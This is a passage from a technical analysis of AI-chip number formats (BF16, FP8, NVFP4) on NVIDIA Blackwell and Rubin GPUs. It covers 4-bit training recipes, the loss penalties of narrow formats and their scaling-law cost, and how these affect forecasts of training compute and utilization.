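NVIDIA did not widen the tensor cores for BF16, so BF16 gains only from the extra blocks and the faster clock. Together these should raise BF16 throughput by a factor of 1.75, to 4.4 petaFLOP/s, but NVIDIA rates the chip at 4. A lower clock of about 2.2 gigahertz for BF16 work, perhaps to stay within the power limit, would explain the difference, but that is a guess.

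The GB300 got its extra FP4 rate in another way. Patel and colleagues report that NVIDIA replaced many of the units for FP64, the 64-bit format used in scientific simulation, with FP4 and FP6 units. The effect shows in the instructions software sends to the tensor cores. Ibarra and colleagues describe an "awkward" FP4 instruction on the GB300 that processes 96 numbers at a time along the summed dimension, and a new one on Rubin that processes 128. Rubin's doubling implies 64 for the GB200. The series 64, 96, 128 matches the FP4 gains per block and per cycle.

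Dally's figures for an older, 45-nanometre manufacturing process show how much area and energy a designer saves by using a narrower format. A 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and uses 3.7 picojoules per multiplication. A 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 1,640 square micrometres and uses 1.1 picojoules, while an 8-bit integer multiplier takes up 282 square micrometres and uses 0.2 picojoules. Replacing a 16-bit multiplier with an 8-bit one therefore frees about five-sixths of its area. The exact figures will differ on Rubin's 3-nanometre process, but designers still have the same reason to devote chip area to narrow formats.

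Rubin also has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, at 336 billion, and a power limit 1.6 to 2.3 times as high, depending on the Blackwell model. Patel and colleagues estimated before the launch that moving the input and output circuits onto separate dies could free 20–30% of the main die. The BF16 rate grew by the same factor as the transistor count, so almost all the improvement beyond simple scaling was in FP8 and FP4. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a bet by NVIDIA that most training and inference will move away from BF16.

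Throughput fell in some formats. NVIDIA's table lists ordinary FP64 at 40 teraFLOP/s on Blackwell and 33 on Rubin. According to its post, Rubin emulates large FP64 matrix multiplications with several passes over narrower units. The drop is larger for INT8, which stores numbers as 8-bit integers. Dally lists about 2,000 trillion INT8 operations per second for the H100 without sparsity, the same as its FP8 rate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists 250 trillion for Rubin. A forecaster who counted INT8 operations would conclude that NVIDIA's GPUs became eight times slower in four years. Rubin processes FP8 numbers seventy times as fast as INT8 numbers, although both are 8 bits wide.

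### What a change of format adds to a trend

Changes of format account for much of the growth that NVIDIA advertises over longer periods. Dally's chart of single-chip inference performance runs from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X, a GPU from 2012, to 4,000 trillion on the H100. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang’s Law* presents this as a 1,000-fold gain in a decade. Dally divides it into four factors:

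| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number format, from FP32 to 8 bits | about 16 |
| Complex instructions | about 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | about 2.5 |
| Sparsity | about 2 |

The chart compares FP32 at one end with sparse 8-bit arithmetic at the other. With ordinary FP32 at both ends, the gain is 17-fold. NVIDIA lists Hopper at 67 teraFLOP/s in that format.

A factor of 16 for going from 32 bits to 8 is close to the saving in multiplier energy, even though the number of bits falls only by a factor of 4. On Dally's figures, that saving is 15.5 times for integers and 18.5 times from FP32 to 8-bit integers. The Next Platform counts only a factor of 4 for precision and credits a factor of 100 to architecture. The format's share therefore depends partly on how the gain is divided, but on either count chip designers cannot repeat it indefinitely, because FP4 has only four bits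 left to cut.

Most of the gain from "complex instructions" has also been made. A chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction, whatever the instruction does. On Dally's figures, this overhead was 2,000% of the useful energy when one instruction did a single multiply-add. It fell to 16% once a tensor-core instruction did a whole block, so removing the rest would help very little. Only the manufacturing process has no such obvious limit, and it contributed a 2.5-fold gain in ten years, or under 10% a year.

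NVIDIA's more recent long-run claims also mix formats. TechSpot reports that Vera Rubin has roughly 100 times the raw compute of the Volta-based DGX-1, an eight-GPU server, and gives the server's peak as 170 teraFLOP/s in FP16. NVIDIA's headline figure for a Vera Rubin superchip is 100 petaFLOP/s, nearly 600 times that peak. The ratio would be 100 if each of the server's eight V100s ran at Dally's 125 teraFLOP/s, for a total of 1 petaFLOP/s, but this would still compare sparse FP4 with FP16. At 16-bit rates for both machines, the superchip is 8 times as fast, with two GPUs instead of eight.

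Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* makes a larger claim without a derivation. Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s is about 2,400 times the 21.2 teraFLOP/s that Dally gives for the P100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of 2016. In 16-bit formats, the gain per chip is about 190 times. Even the larger gain leaves a factor of about 17,000 unexplained, which most likely comes from comparing a large installation with a much smaller machine. The 40-million figure is therefore unsuitable as a growth rate for chips.

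To see what a format change does to a trend, suppose the rate in a fixed format grows by a factor $g$ each year, and that at some point in a period of $T$ years developers switch to a format that is $k$ times as fast. The growth that someone measures across the whole period is

$$g \times k^{1/T}$$

From FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on Rubin, $g$ is 1.72, $k$ is 2 and $T$ is 4, so annual growth is $1.72 \times 2^{1/4} = 2.05$×. Extending that rate for four more years assumes that another format switch will double throughput again, but halving the bits again would leave two, which can represent only four values. Without another switch, Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s grows to about 310 by 2030 instead of 619. If growth is measured from dense BF16 to sparse FP4, $k$ is 12.5, and the extrapolation is too high by that factor if the gain from changing formats doesn't recur.

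Rubin offers some evidence that the supply of narrower formats is running out. Ibarra and colleagues describe a new mode that stores each weight as a three-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values, which a block of 512 weights shares. This saves memory and the time to fetch the weights, but the tensor core looks up each value and multiplies in FP8, so the arithmetic can run no faster than the FP8 rate, which is half the dense FP4 rate. ServeTheHome's account of NVIDIA's roadmap also supports this, since FP8 in 2023 and then NVFP4 are followed in 2026 by adaptive sparsity rather than a narrower format.

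A number format can also improve without using fewer bits. In his talk, Dally proposed storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. At four bits, he gives a worst-case rounding error of 9% for a logarithmic format, 13% for floating point and 33% for integers. Addition becomes harder, because the chip has to convert the numbers back first. He also described an experimental chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, ten times the H100's figure, though at a very low voltage and with half of the input values zero. One of its techniques, a separate scale factor for every 16 to 64 numbers, is already part of NVFP4. A logarithmic format could bring another jump, but a forecaster should model it as a separate step with its own date and probability, not as part of the yearly growth.

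Even FP8's growth of 1.72× a year cannot continue indefinitely, because part of it came from NVIDIA giving FP8 a larger share of the chip. FP8 ran at twice the BF16 rate on the H100 and runs at 4.4 times that rate on Rubin, a shift that accounts for a factor of 2.2 in FP8's total growth of 8.8×. BF16's 1.42× a year probably understates the pace of improvement, since the designers limited BF16 throughput in favour of narrower formats. For a period with no further change of format, a growth rate between the two seems the most defensible assumption. Over four years, projections from the two rates differ by a factor of 2.2.

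## Which precision to assume for training

The best single assumption for a large training run today is FP8, which has a dense rate of 17.5 petaFLOP/s on Rubin. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because the companies with the largest runs rarely disclose which number format they use.

### What developers use

The most systematic count of training formats is Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). Epoch AI used a script to search the technical reports and code of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision". It then used GPT-4.1 to classify each model's training format from the text around the matches, which gave a format for 272 models. FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of models, and became the default within five. By May 2025 BF16 was near the end of that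 cycle, and Epoch AI projected that FP8 could be standard by around 2028, with 4-bit formats possibly following.

The labels look sound. Epoch AI compared the script with 194 hand-made labels and found 8 mistakes, and it saw very similar trends in a larger set of 570 models with a known format. The missing models are a bigger problem, because many are recent, high-profile systems whose developers publish little about training. Epoch AI notes that early adopters of a format tend to be near the frontier, often around or above the 90th percentile of compute for their year. The models most likely to have used FP8 early are therefore also the most likely to be missing, so 2028 is probably too late for the largest runs.

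Other statements support an earlier date. NVIDIA wrote in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* that FP8 training "is now widely adopted", but it gave no count, and it sells the chips that make FP8 worthwhile. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit rates in *AI Chip Sales* because it understands that major labs now train in 8-bit formats. Epoch AI follows the field closely, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

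Training reports that name a format are consistent with this, but the named format may not be the one used for all the computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes reusing an existing FP8 training framework for a later stage in which the model adapts to 4-bit weights. Software rounds the weights to FP4, then converts them back to FP8 before multiplying. The stage therefore runs at the chip's FP8 rate, and a forecaster who saw "FP4 training" in the report and used the FP4 rate would be wrong by a factor of two on Rubin. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained in FP8 from the first step, but only 72% of its computation ran in FP8.

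Software support has also matured. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's library for training large models, lists three FP8 recipes, "each validated at scale". It recommends one for Hopper and another, MXFP8, for Blackwell. MXFP8 gives each block of 32 numbers its own power-of-two scale factor. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Hopper can multiply FP8 numbers but has no instruction that reads those scale factors.

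BF16 is still used for training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters released in December 2025, on 25 trillion tokens in BF16. It trained the two larger models in the family, Super and Ultra, in NVFP4.

### Rounding one block to NVFP4

Whether others will follow depends on how much 4-bit rounding reduces model quality. NVFP4 gives every 16 neighbouring numbers a shared scale factor, which matches the few values E2M1 can represent to the range of those numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes the procedure. Suppose the largest magnitude in a whole tensor (an array of weights, activations or gradients) is 26.88, and the largest in one block of 16 is 2.10.

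The tensor's scale comes first. The largest values of E2M1 and E4M3 are 6 and 448, so the scale is

$$\frac{6 \times 448}{26.88} = 100$$

Software next computes the block's scale. Dividing by 0.35 would map 2.10 onto 6, but the chip stores the scale in E4M3, so software multiplies 0.35 by 100 and rounds the result to the nearest E4M3 value. Between 32 and 64, E4M3 has only the multiples of 4, so 35 becomes 36 and the block's scale becomes 0.36. Software then divides each number by 0.36 and rounds the result to the nearest E2M1 value. The multiplication effectively uses this rounded value times 0.36.

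| Number | ÷ 0.36 | FP4 | Restored | Number | ÷ 0.36 | FP4 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| −0.31 | −0.86 | −1 | −0.36 | −0.66 | −1.83 | −2 | −0.72 |
| 0.54 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 2.10 | 5.83 | 6 | 2.16 | 1.05 | 2.92 | 3 | 1.08 |
| −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.5 | −0.18 | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 2.22 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.36 |
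| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 | −2.64 | −3 | −1.08 |
| −1.75 | −4.86 | −4 | −1.44 | 1.30 | 3.61 | 4 | 1.44 |

After decoding, the largest number is off by 3%. The second largest, −1.75, is off by 18% because E2M1 has no values between 4 and 6. The three smallest numbers become zero. The block takes 16 × 4 bits plus 8 bits for its scale, or 4.5 bits per number.

The competing 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. If these numbers were the largest in such a block, the ideal scale of 0.35 would round up to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 would turn 2.10 into 4.2, which rounds to 4, so no number in the block would use the value 6. The −0.12 would also round to zero.

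### The recipe

When NVIDIA trained models with every linear layer in FP4 and no other precautions, they diverged, meaning that their loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) rose instead of falling. NVIDIA's recipe combines four remedies, and removing any one of them made the loss worse in tests on its 12-billion-parameter model.

The simplest technique is to exempt some layers from 4-bit precision. NVIDIA recommends leaving about 15% of the network in BF16 or MXFP8, mostly at the end, where 4-bit rounding caused the largest errors in the weight gradients. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the linear layers in the first two and last eight of 62 blocks stayed in BF16. Further tests suggested that keeping only the last four blocks in BF16 would have been enough.

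NVIDIA uses stochastic rounding for gradients. Ordinary rounding always turns the −1.75 in the table into −1.44. Stochastic rounding turns it into −1.44 57% of the time and −2.16 43% of the time, so the average is −1.75. Over many training steps, the errors then tend to cancel instead of pushing the weights in one direction. NVIDIA keeps ordinary rounding for weights and activations because the individual errors of stochastic rounding are larger and made training diverge.

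The Hadamard transform deals with outliers. A very large number gives its whole block a large scale, which makes its neighbours round to zero. The transform replaces the numbers with scaled sums and differences. For example, 12, 1, −1 and 0 become 6, 5, 7 and 6. If software applies the matching transform to the other matrix in the multiplication, the two transforms cancel and the exact product stays the same. NVIDIA transforms 16 numbers at a time, flips some signs at random, and uses the transform only in the multiplication that computes how the weights should change.

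For weights, the recipe also shares each scale across a 16 × 16 square of numbers instead of a row of 16. The backward pass transposes the weight matrix, so with row blocks the same weight could round to different values in the forward and backward passes. The gradients would then be computed for a slightly different network from the one used in the forward pass. A square block contains the same weights after transposition, so both passes use the same rounded values.

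NVIDIA keeps everything else in higher precision. The embeddings, normalisation steps, output layer and multiplications inside attention use BF16 or FP32, and the optimizer keeps its own copy of the weights in FP32. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) also moves part of attention to NVFP4 in models of about a billion parameters, but keeps three error-sensitive attention multiplications in BF16.

### How well 4-bit training has worked

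NVIDIA tested the recipe by training its 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. For most of the run, the NVFP4 model's validation loss, measured on text outside the training data, was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's. The gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, as the learning rate (the size of each weight update) fell. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 and the FP8 model 62.62. The NVFP4 model averaged lower on code (56.67 against 59.52) and higher on multilingual tests (80.24 against 77.93). NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the shortfall on code.

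That run tested quality but not speed. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that the earlier work simulated NVFP4 by rounding the inputs to 4 bits and then multiplying them in BF16. For the Nemotron 3 models, NVIDIA used the chip's real 4-bit arithmetic. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Super, which has about 12 billion active parameters, was trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4 from start to finish. The final 15% of the network and the attention projections stayed in BF16.

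*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes what NVIDIA believes to be the largest stable NVFP4 run so far, which trained a model with 55 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The parameter rule gives $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for this run, about a sixth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Public evidence for 4-bit training is therefore limited to runs much smaller than the largest of 2024, let alone those a forecaster wants to project.

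To compare NVFP4 with BF16, NVIDIA took copies of Ultra at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them entirely to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the NVFP4 run's loss was less than 0.4% worse than the copies' loss. The gap might have been larger against a second Ultra trained in BF16 from the start, since a model already trained in 4-bit for trillions of tokens may need more than 74 billion tokens to catch up with one. The copies taken at 5 and 10 trillion tokens were still slightly widening their lead over the NVFP4 run when the tests ended.

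Ultra's training also diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a change in how it summed gradients for the output layer, which was unrelated to FP4. It never explained the second, at around 16 trillion. Switching to BF16 did not stop the second divergence, which is evidence against FP4 as the direct cause, but earlier 4-bit training could still have done damage. NVIDIA lowered the learning rate earlier than planned and cut the run to 20 trillion tokens.

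*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) compares variants of the recipe on a dense 8-billion-parameter model and on the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. After 1 trillion tokens, the best variant's training loss was less than 1.2% worse than BF16 for the dense model and less than 0.81% worse for Nano. This improved on NVIDIA's original recipe by 0.24 percentage points for the dense model and 0.36 for Nano. Repeated runs differed by about 0.06% or less, so the improvements are unlikely to be due to chance.

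The same experiments suggest that exempting those layers is necessary. Even with the best variant, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in NVFP4. The ranking of the variants didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. Success with 4-bit training in a short, small experiment is therefore weak evidence about a run of 20 trillion tokens.

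Seven of that comparison's ten authors work at NVIDIA. The other three are at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, and one of them is also at Red Hat AI. Studies from other groups are smaller or harder to interpret. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) cut the gap to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.59% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on only 60 billion tokens. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested models up to a 124-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and still found a measurable gap with both of its FP4 recipes.

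*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) partly contradicts the finding about exempt layers. It reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers, and then finishing in BF16. The model has an unusual design that normalises its values, which might limit outliers, though that is a guess. Its developers used NVIDIA's software and data, so this is an independent replication of the method but not of the whole pipeline.

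| Model | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 60 billion | BF16 | 0.59% | *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* |
| 8B | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 30B, 3B active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 8B active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.6% | *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* |
| 12B | 10 trillion | FP8 | about 1.5% | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
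| 550B, 55B active | 20 trillion | BF16 copies | under 0.4% | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

### What a 1% loss gap costs

A gap of 1% sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly with compute that closing even a small gap can be expensive. To put a price on it, one needs a scaling law. The usual one, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 and *QuEST* (2025) adopts, predicts loss from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

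$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. If a developer divides compute $C$ between parameters and tokens in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as

$$L - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \approx 0.154$$

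Take a model that would reach a loss of 2.0 in BF16 but ends up 1% worse, at 2.02, in FP4. Its distance from the floor is 0.33 instead of 0.31. A BF16 run could have ended at 2.02 with less compute, and the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.33}{0.31}\right)^{1/0.154} \approx 1.5$$

So the FP4 run used 1.5 times as much compute as a BF16 run would have needed to reach the same loss. The factor would be 1.2 for a gap of 0.4%, the upper figure for Ultra, and 1.8 for a gap of 1.5%.

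These factors depend heavily on the constants, especially the floor. The table gives the factor for a 1% gap at a loss of 2.0 under other plausible-looking values of the constants.

| Floor $E$ | $\gamma = 0.12$ | $\gamma = 0.154$ | $\gamma = 0.18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 1.50× | 1.37× | 1.31× |
| 1.69 | 1.68× | 1.50× | 1.42× |
| 1.80 | 2.21× | 1.86× | 1.70× |

The starting loss matters even more. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a 1% gap in loss corresponds to a factor of 1.2 in compute for a model with a loss of 2.5, but 2.7 for a model with a loss of 1.8. These constants only suit data like theirs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* plots training losses of roughly 1.2 to 1.7, most of which would be below the lowest loss their formula allows. Differences in text and tokenization shift the loss scale, so the formula shouldn't be applied directly to Ultra.

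NVIDIA made one measurement that doesn't depend on the constants. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, its loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens, and therefore 36% more compute, to match the NVFP4 model. For a model of that size, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that closing a 1% gap would take 54% more tokens. The formula may therefore overestimate the extra compute somewhat, but a single comparison between two 4-bit formats isn't enough to establish that.

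The same conversion gives a much smaller penalty for FP8. *Puro-2B* reports a loss 0.003 to 0.004 higher than with BF16. After adjusting for that difference, it puts the net gain from FP8 at 1.34×, compared with 1.36× in raw throughput, so the penalty is only about 1.5% of the compute.

The quality penalty matters when predicting a model's capability from compute, because FLOP counts don't reflect precision. On Rubin, a penalty of 1.5× would cancel most of the twofold gain from switching from FP8 to FP4.

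### Does the loss gap matter?

Supporters of 4-bit training reply that benchmark scores match even where the loss doesn't, and that a developer who cares about the loss can finish the run in a wider format. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training made the loss match FP8's. Switching only the forward pass, about 6% of all the computation, cut the gap in loss from 1.5% to 0.5%. If that works at larger scale, a 1.5% gap should not count as a permanent reduction in compute.

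However, finishing training in BF16 adds relatively more time as the speed gap between BF16 and FP4 widens. At Rubin's peak rates, 18% of the operations in BF16 would take about twice as long as the other 82% in FP4. MXFP8 would be faster than BF16, and NVIDIA suggests it might be enough. When the company tried MXFP8 on Nemotron 3 Super from 19 to 20.6 trillion tokens, the loss improved but benchmark scores did not, and it kept NVFP4 until the end of training.

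Matching benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the scores are noisy. Agrusa and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe, and its MMLU-Pro scores varied by almost 10%. A test that noisy cannot detect a quality loss of a few per cent. The 12-billion-parameter model's 5% deficit on code also does not prove harm, since code scores varied by about as much between identical runs.

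A more targeted test did find that training with NVFP4 slows the learning of facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), two independent researchers, Lu and Zhang, trained small models on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times, then asked for details such as a person's birth city. With NVFP4, a model needed 1.32 times as many exposures as with BF16 to recall the same share of facts, although its loss was only about 0.5% worse. When the biographies were mixed into ordinary web text, it needed 1.52 times as many exposures, and its loss was 2% worse. Facts that appear frequently in the training data account for most of the loss, so slower learning of rare facts barely affects it.

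Part of this came from running the finished model in 4 bits. When Lu and Zhang tested both models in BF16, the factors fell to 1.26 and 1.30. Their version of NVIDIA's recipe closed 60% of the loss gap in the biography-only setting but 42% of the gap in exposures. Lu and Zhang simulated the 4-bit arithmetic and used models with no more than about 100 million parameters, so the factors may not carry over to large models. If they do, 4-bit training would most weaken a model's knowledge of obscure facts, which common benchmarks barely test.

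### Scaling laws for precision

Instead of pricing each experiment's gap separately, one can build precision into the scaling law. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in a narrower format acts like a reduction in the number of parameters. In the form that *QuEST* and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) use, the law becomes

$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(N \cdot f(P)\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

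where $P$ is the number of bits and $f(P)$ rises towards 1 as $P$ grows. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a 1% gap in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens corresponds to $f = 0.72$. The model performs like one with 5.8 billion parameters.

The argument for narrow formats is that if 4-bit operations are cheap enough, a developer can train a larger model for the same money and more than make up for the parameters effectively lost to low precision. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training larger models in lower precision may be the best use of compute. *QuEST* reports that about 4 bits gives the best trade-off with its training method.

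Later work casts doubt on the exact form of Kumar and colleagues' law. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found significant deviations from it at low precision and proposed a replacement, in which more data makes a low-precision model worse beyond some number of tokens. That limit is higher for larger models, wider formats and smaller blocks. NVIDIA's long runs show no sign of reaching it, since Ultra's gap was about the same at 10 trillion tokens as at 5 trillion. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) says that low-precision scaling is still understood mostly empirically.

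For a forecast, it matters most whether the penalty grows or shrinks with scale, and it seems to shrink. NVIDIA found a gap of just under 1% with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% with 8 billion. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* fitted a gap that decreases with compute but does not vanish. However, a smaller gap does not necessarily take less compute to close, because larger models are closer to the floor, where each tenth of a per cent takes more compute.

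### A format mix by year

Even when a run uses FP4, a forecaster cannot simply apply the FP4 rate to it, because some of the work stays in other formats. If a share $s$ of the operations runs at rate $r_1$ and the rest at $r_2$, the combined peak rate is

$$\frac{1}{s/r_1 + (1-s)/r_2}$$

The table applies this to a run that does 85% of its operations in FP4, in petaFLOP/s per GPU. These are ceilings before utilization.

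| GPU | All FP8 | 85% FP4, 15% BF16 | 85% FP4, 15% FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 5 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| GB300 | 5 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| Rubin | 17.5 | 16.2 | 30.4 |

On Rubin, the 15% in BF16 would take 61% of the time, and the run would have a lower ceiling than one entirely in FP8. Real FP8 runs also keep some layers in BF16, which lowers their ceiling. Still, NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe is worthwhile on Rubin only if developers move the exempt layers to FP8. NVIDIA says MXFP8 is an option for those layers, but it has mostly used BF16 in its own large runs.

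The next table gives the share of chip time in large pretraining that goes to runs whose main format is BF16, FP8 or FP4. These shares are estimates based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Year | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2026 | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 2027 | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| 2028 | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| 2030 | 5% | 45% | 50% |

The FP8 column assumes faster adoption than Epoch AI's projection because of the missing closed models. If FP4 followed Epoch AI's three-year pattern, starting from NVIDIA's first long run in 2025, half of runs would use it by 2028. The table assumes slower adoption because nearly all the large-scale evidence comes from one company, and because moving from FP8 to FP4 brings a smaller gain and a larger loss of quality than moving from BF16 to FP8. Hopper chips, which have no FP4 rate, will also remain in use for some years.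 A report of NVFP4 pretraining from a second frontier developer would justify bringing the FP4 column forward by about a year.

A forecaster who wants a single format should use FP8 through 2028, with BF16 as the low case and FP4 as the high case. On Rubin, the 2028 mix averages 15.7 petaFLOP/s if 4-bit runs keep their exempt layers in BF16 and 20.7 petaFLOP/s if those layers use FP8. Both are within 20% of 17.5 petaFLOP/s, the rate for FP8 alone.

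## How much of the peak rate training reaches

A GB200 can do four times as many operations per second in FP4 as in BF16. But when NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama 3 8B language model, switching from BF16 to NVFP4 made training only 1.59 times as fast. The throughputs below come from NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*. Utilization is each throughput divided by the GB200's dense peak.

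| Format | Throughput, teraFLOP/s per GPU | Speed-up over BF16 | Dense peak, teraFLOP/s | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | – | 2,500 | 47% |
| FP8 | 1,547 | 1.33× | 5,000 | 31% |
| MXFP8 | 1,540 | 1.32× | 5,000 | 31% |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59× | 10,000 | 18.5% |

Multiplying the BF16 utilization of 47% by the FP4 peak would give a forecast of about 4,660 teraFLOP/s, two and a half times what the chip delivered. A forecaster who changes the number format therefore needs a new utilization figure.

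The hardware was probably the GB200. NVIDIA names the GB200 NVL72 in its caption but mentions standalone B200s in its description of the experiments. For one software release, NVIDIA's *Performance Summary Archive* lists the same model with block-scaled FP8 at 1,540 teraFLOP/s on a GB200, which matches the table exactly, and 1,513 on a B200. If the chips were B200s, their lower peaks would raise the utilizations to 52%, 34% and 21%, and the speed-ups would stay the same.

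The NVFP4 run also used a larger micro-batch, with each GPU processing four texts at once instead of two. Larger batches usually keep a GPU busier, so the 1.59× is not purely due to faster arithmetic. That figure is still a fair measure of what a developer gains, since NVIDIA could double the micro-batch only because 4-bit numbers take less memory.

### Why a fourfold peak gave 1.59×

Suppose that a share $f$ of the time in a BF16 training step goes on work that speeds up with the format, and that the rest takes as long as before. If $r$ is the ratio of the two peak rates, the new step takes $(1-f) + f/r$ of the old time, so

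$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/r}$$

This is Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a job. Solving it for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{1 - 1/\text{speed-up}}{1 - 1/r}$$

$f$ is 0.49 both for FP8, with a speed-up of 1.33 and $r = 2$, and for NVFP4, with a speed-up of 1.59 and $r = 4$.

If a BF16 training step takes 100 milliseconds, lower-precision formats speed up about 49 milliseconds of it and leave the other 51 unchanged. FP8 cuts the 49 milliseconds to about 25, so the step takes 76. NVFP4 cuts them to 12, so the step takes 63, four-fifths of which is work the format doesn't speed up. Even infinitely fast tensor cores would only reduce the step to 51 milliseconds, a speed-up of just under 2 times.

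The same reasoning converts a BF16 utilization into one for a narrower format:

$$\text{utilization} = \frac{\text{BF16 utilization}}{r(1-f) + f}$$

With 46.6% and $f = 0.494$, this gives 30.9% for $r = 2$ and 18.5% for $r = 4$, as measured.

The two values of $f$ agree so closely partly by luck. NVIDIA kept four of the model's 32 blocks in BF16 for the NVFP4 run and two for the FP8 run, which should have made $f$ smaller for NVFP4, but the larger micro-batch had the opposite effect. $f$ is best treated as a fitted number that absorbs such differences.

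A common mistake is to average the speed-ups instead of adding the times. In *Pre-Training Large Language Models with FP8*, Baisya (2025) supposes that 75% of a model's operations run twice as fast in FP8 and 25% run at the old speed. He reports an average speed-up of 1.5 (it is actually 1.75), whereas Amdahl's law gives 1.6. He then measured a gain of only 10–15% on B200s with PyTorch's general-purpose tools, which corresponds to an $f$ of about 0.2. His 75% was a share of operations, which is a poor guide to the share of time.

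### What fills the rest of the step

The NVFP4 recipe leaves some multiplications in BF16. With texts of 8,192 tokens, attention accounts for about an eighth of Llama 3 8B's operations and the output layer for another 6%, and both stay in wide formats. Adding the four exempt blocks brings the BF16 share of the NVFP4 run to about 29% of operations. If all the multiplications in the BF16 run went equally fast, about half of that run's time went on multiplications that NVFP4 speeds up, a fifth on multiplications that it leaves unchanged, and 30% on everything else. This rough split would mean that the BF16 run's multiplications ran at about two-thirds of their rated peak.

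Much of "everything else" is memory traffic. Each feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B has three large multiplications and one element-wise step, which combines two sets of 14,336 numbers per token into one. For a micro-batch of two texts, that step moves 1.4 gigabytes in BF16. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* lists the memory bandwidth as 8 terabytes per second, so the step takes at least 0.18 milliseconds. At peak rates, the three multiplications take 2.3 milliseconds in BF16 and 0.58 in FP4. Because only the multiplications get faster, the element-wise step rises from 8% of their time to 30%. Software can avoid some of this traffic by fusing the step with a multiplication, so that the numbers never leave the chip.

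Narrow formats also create work that a BF16 run avoids, because the GPU has to scale and round the numbers before each multiplication.

The rest is mostly waiting for other GPUs. In a post on the June 2026 round of the MLPerf benchmark, NVIDIA puts numbers on several fixes for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters:

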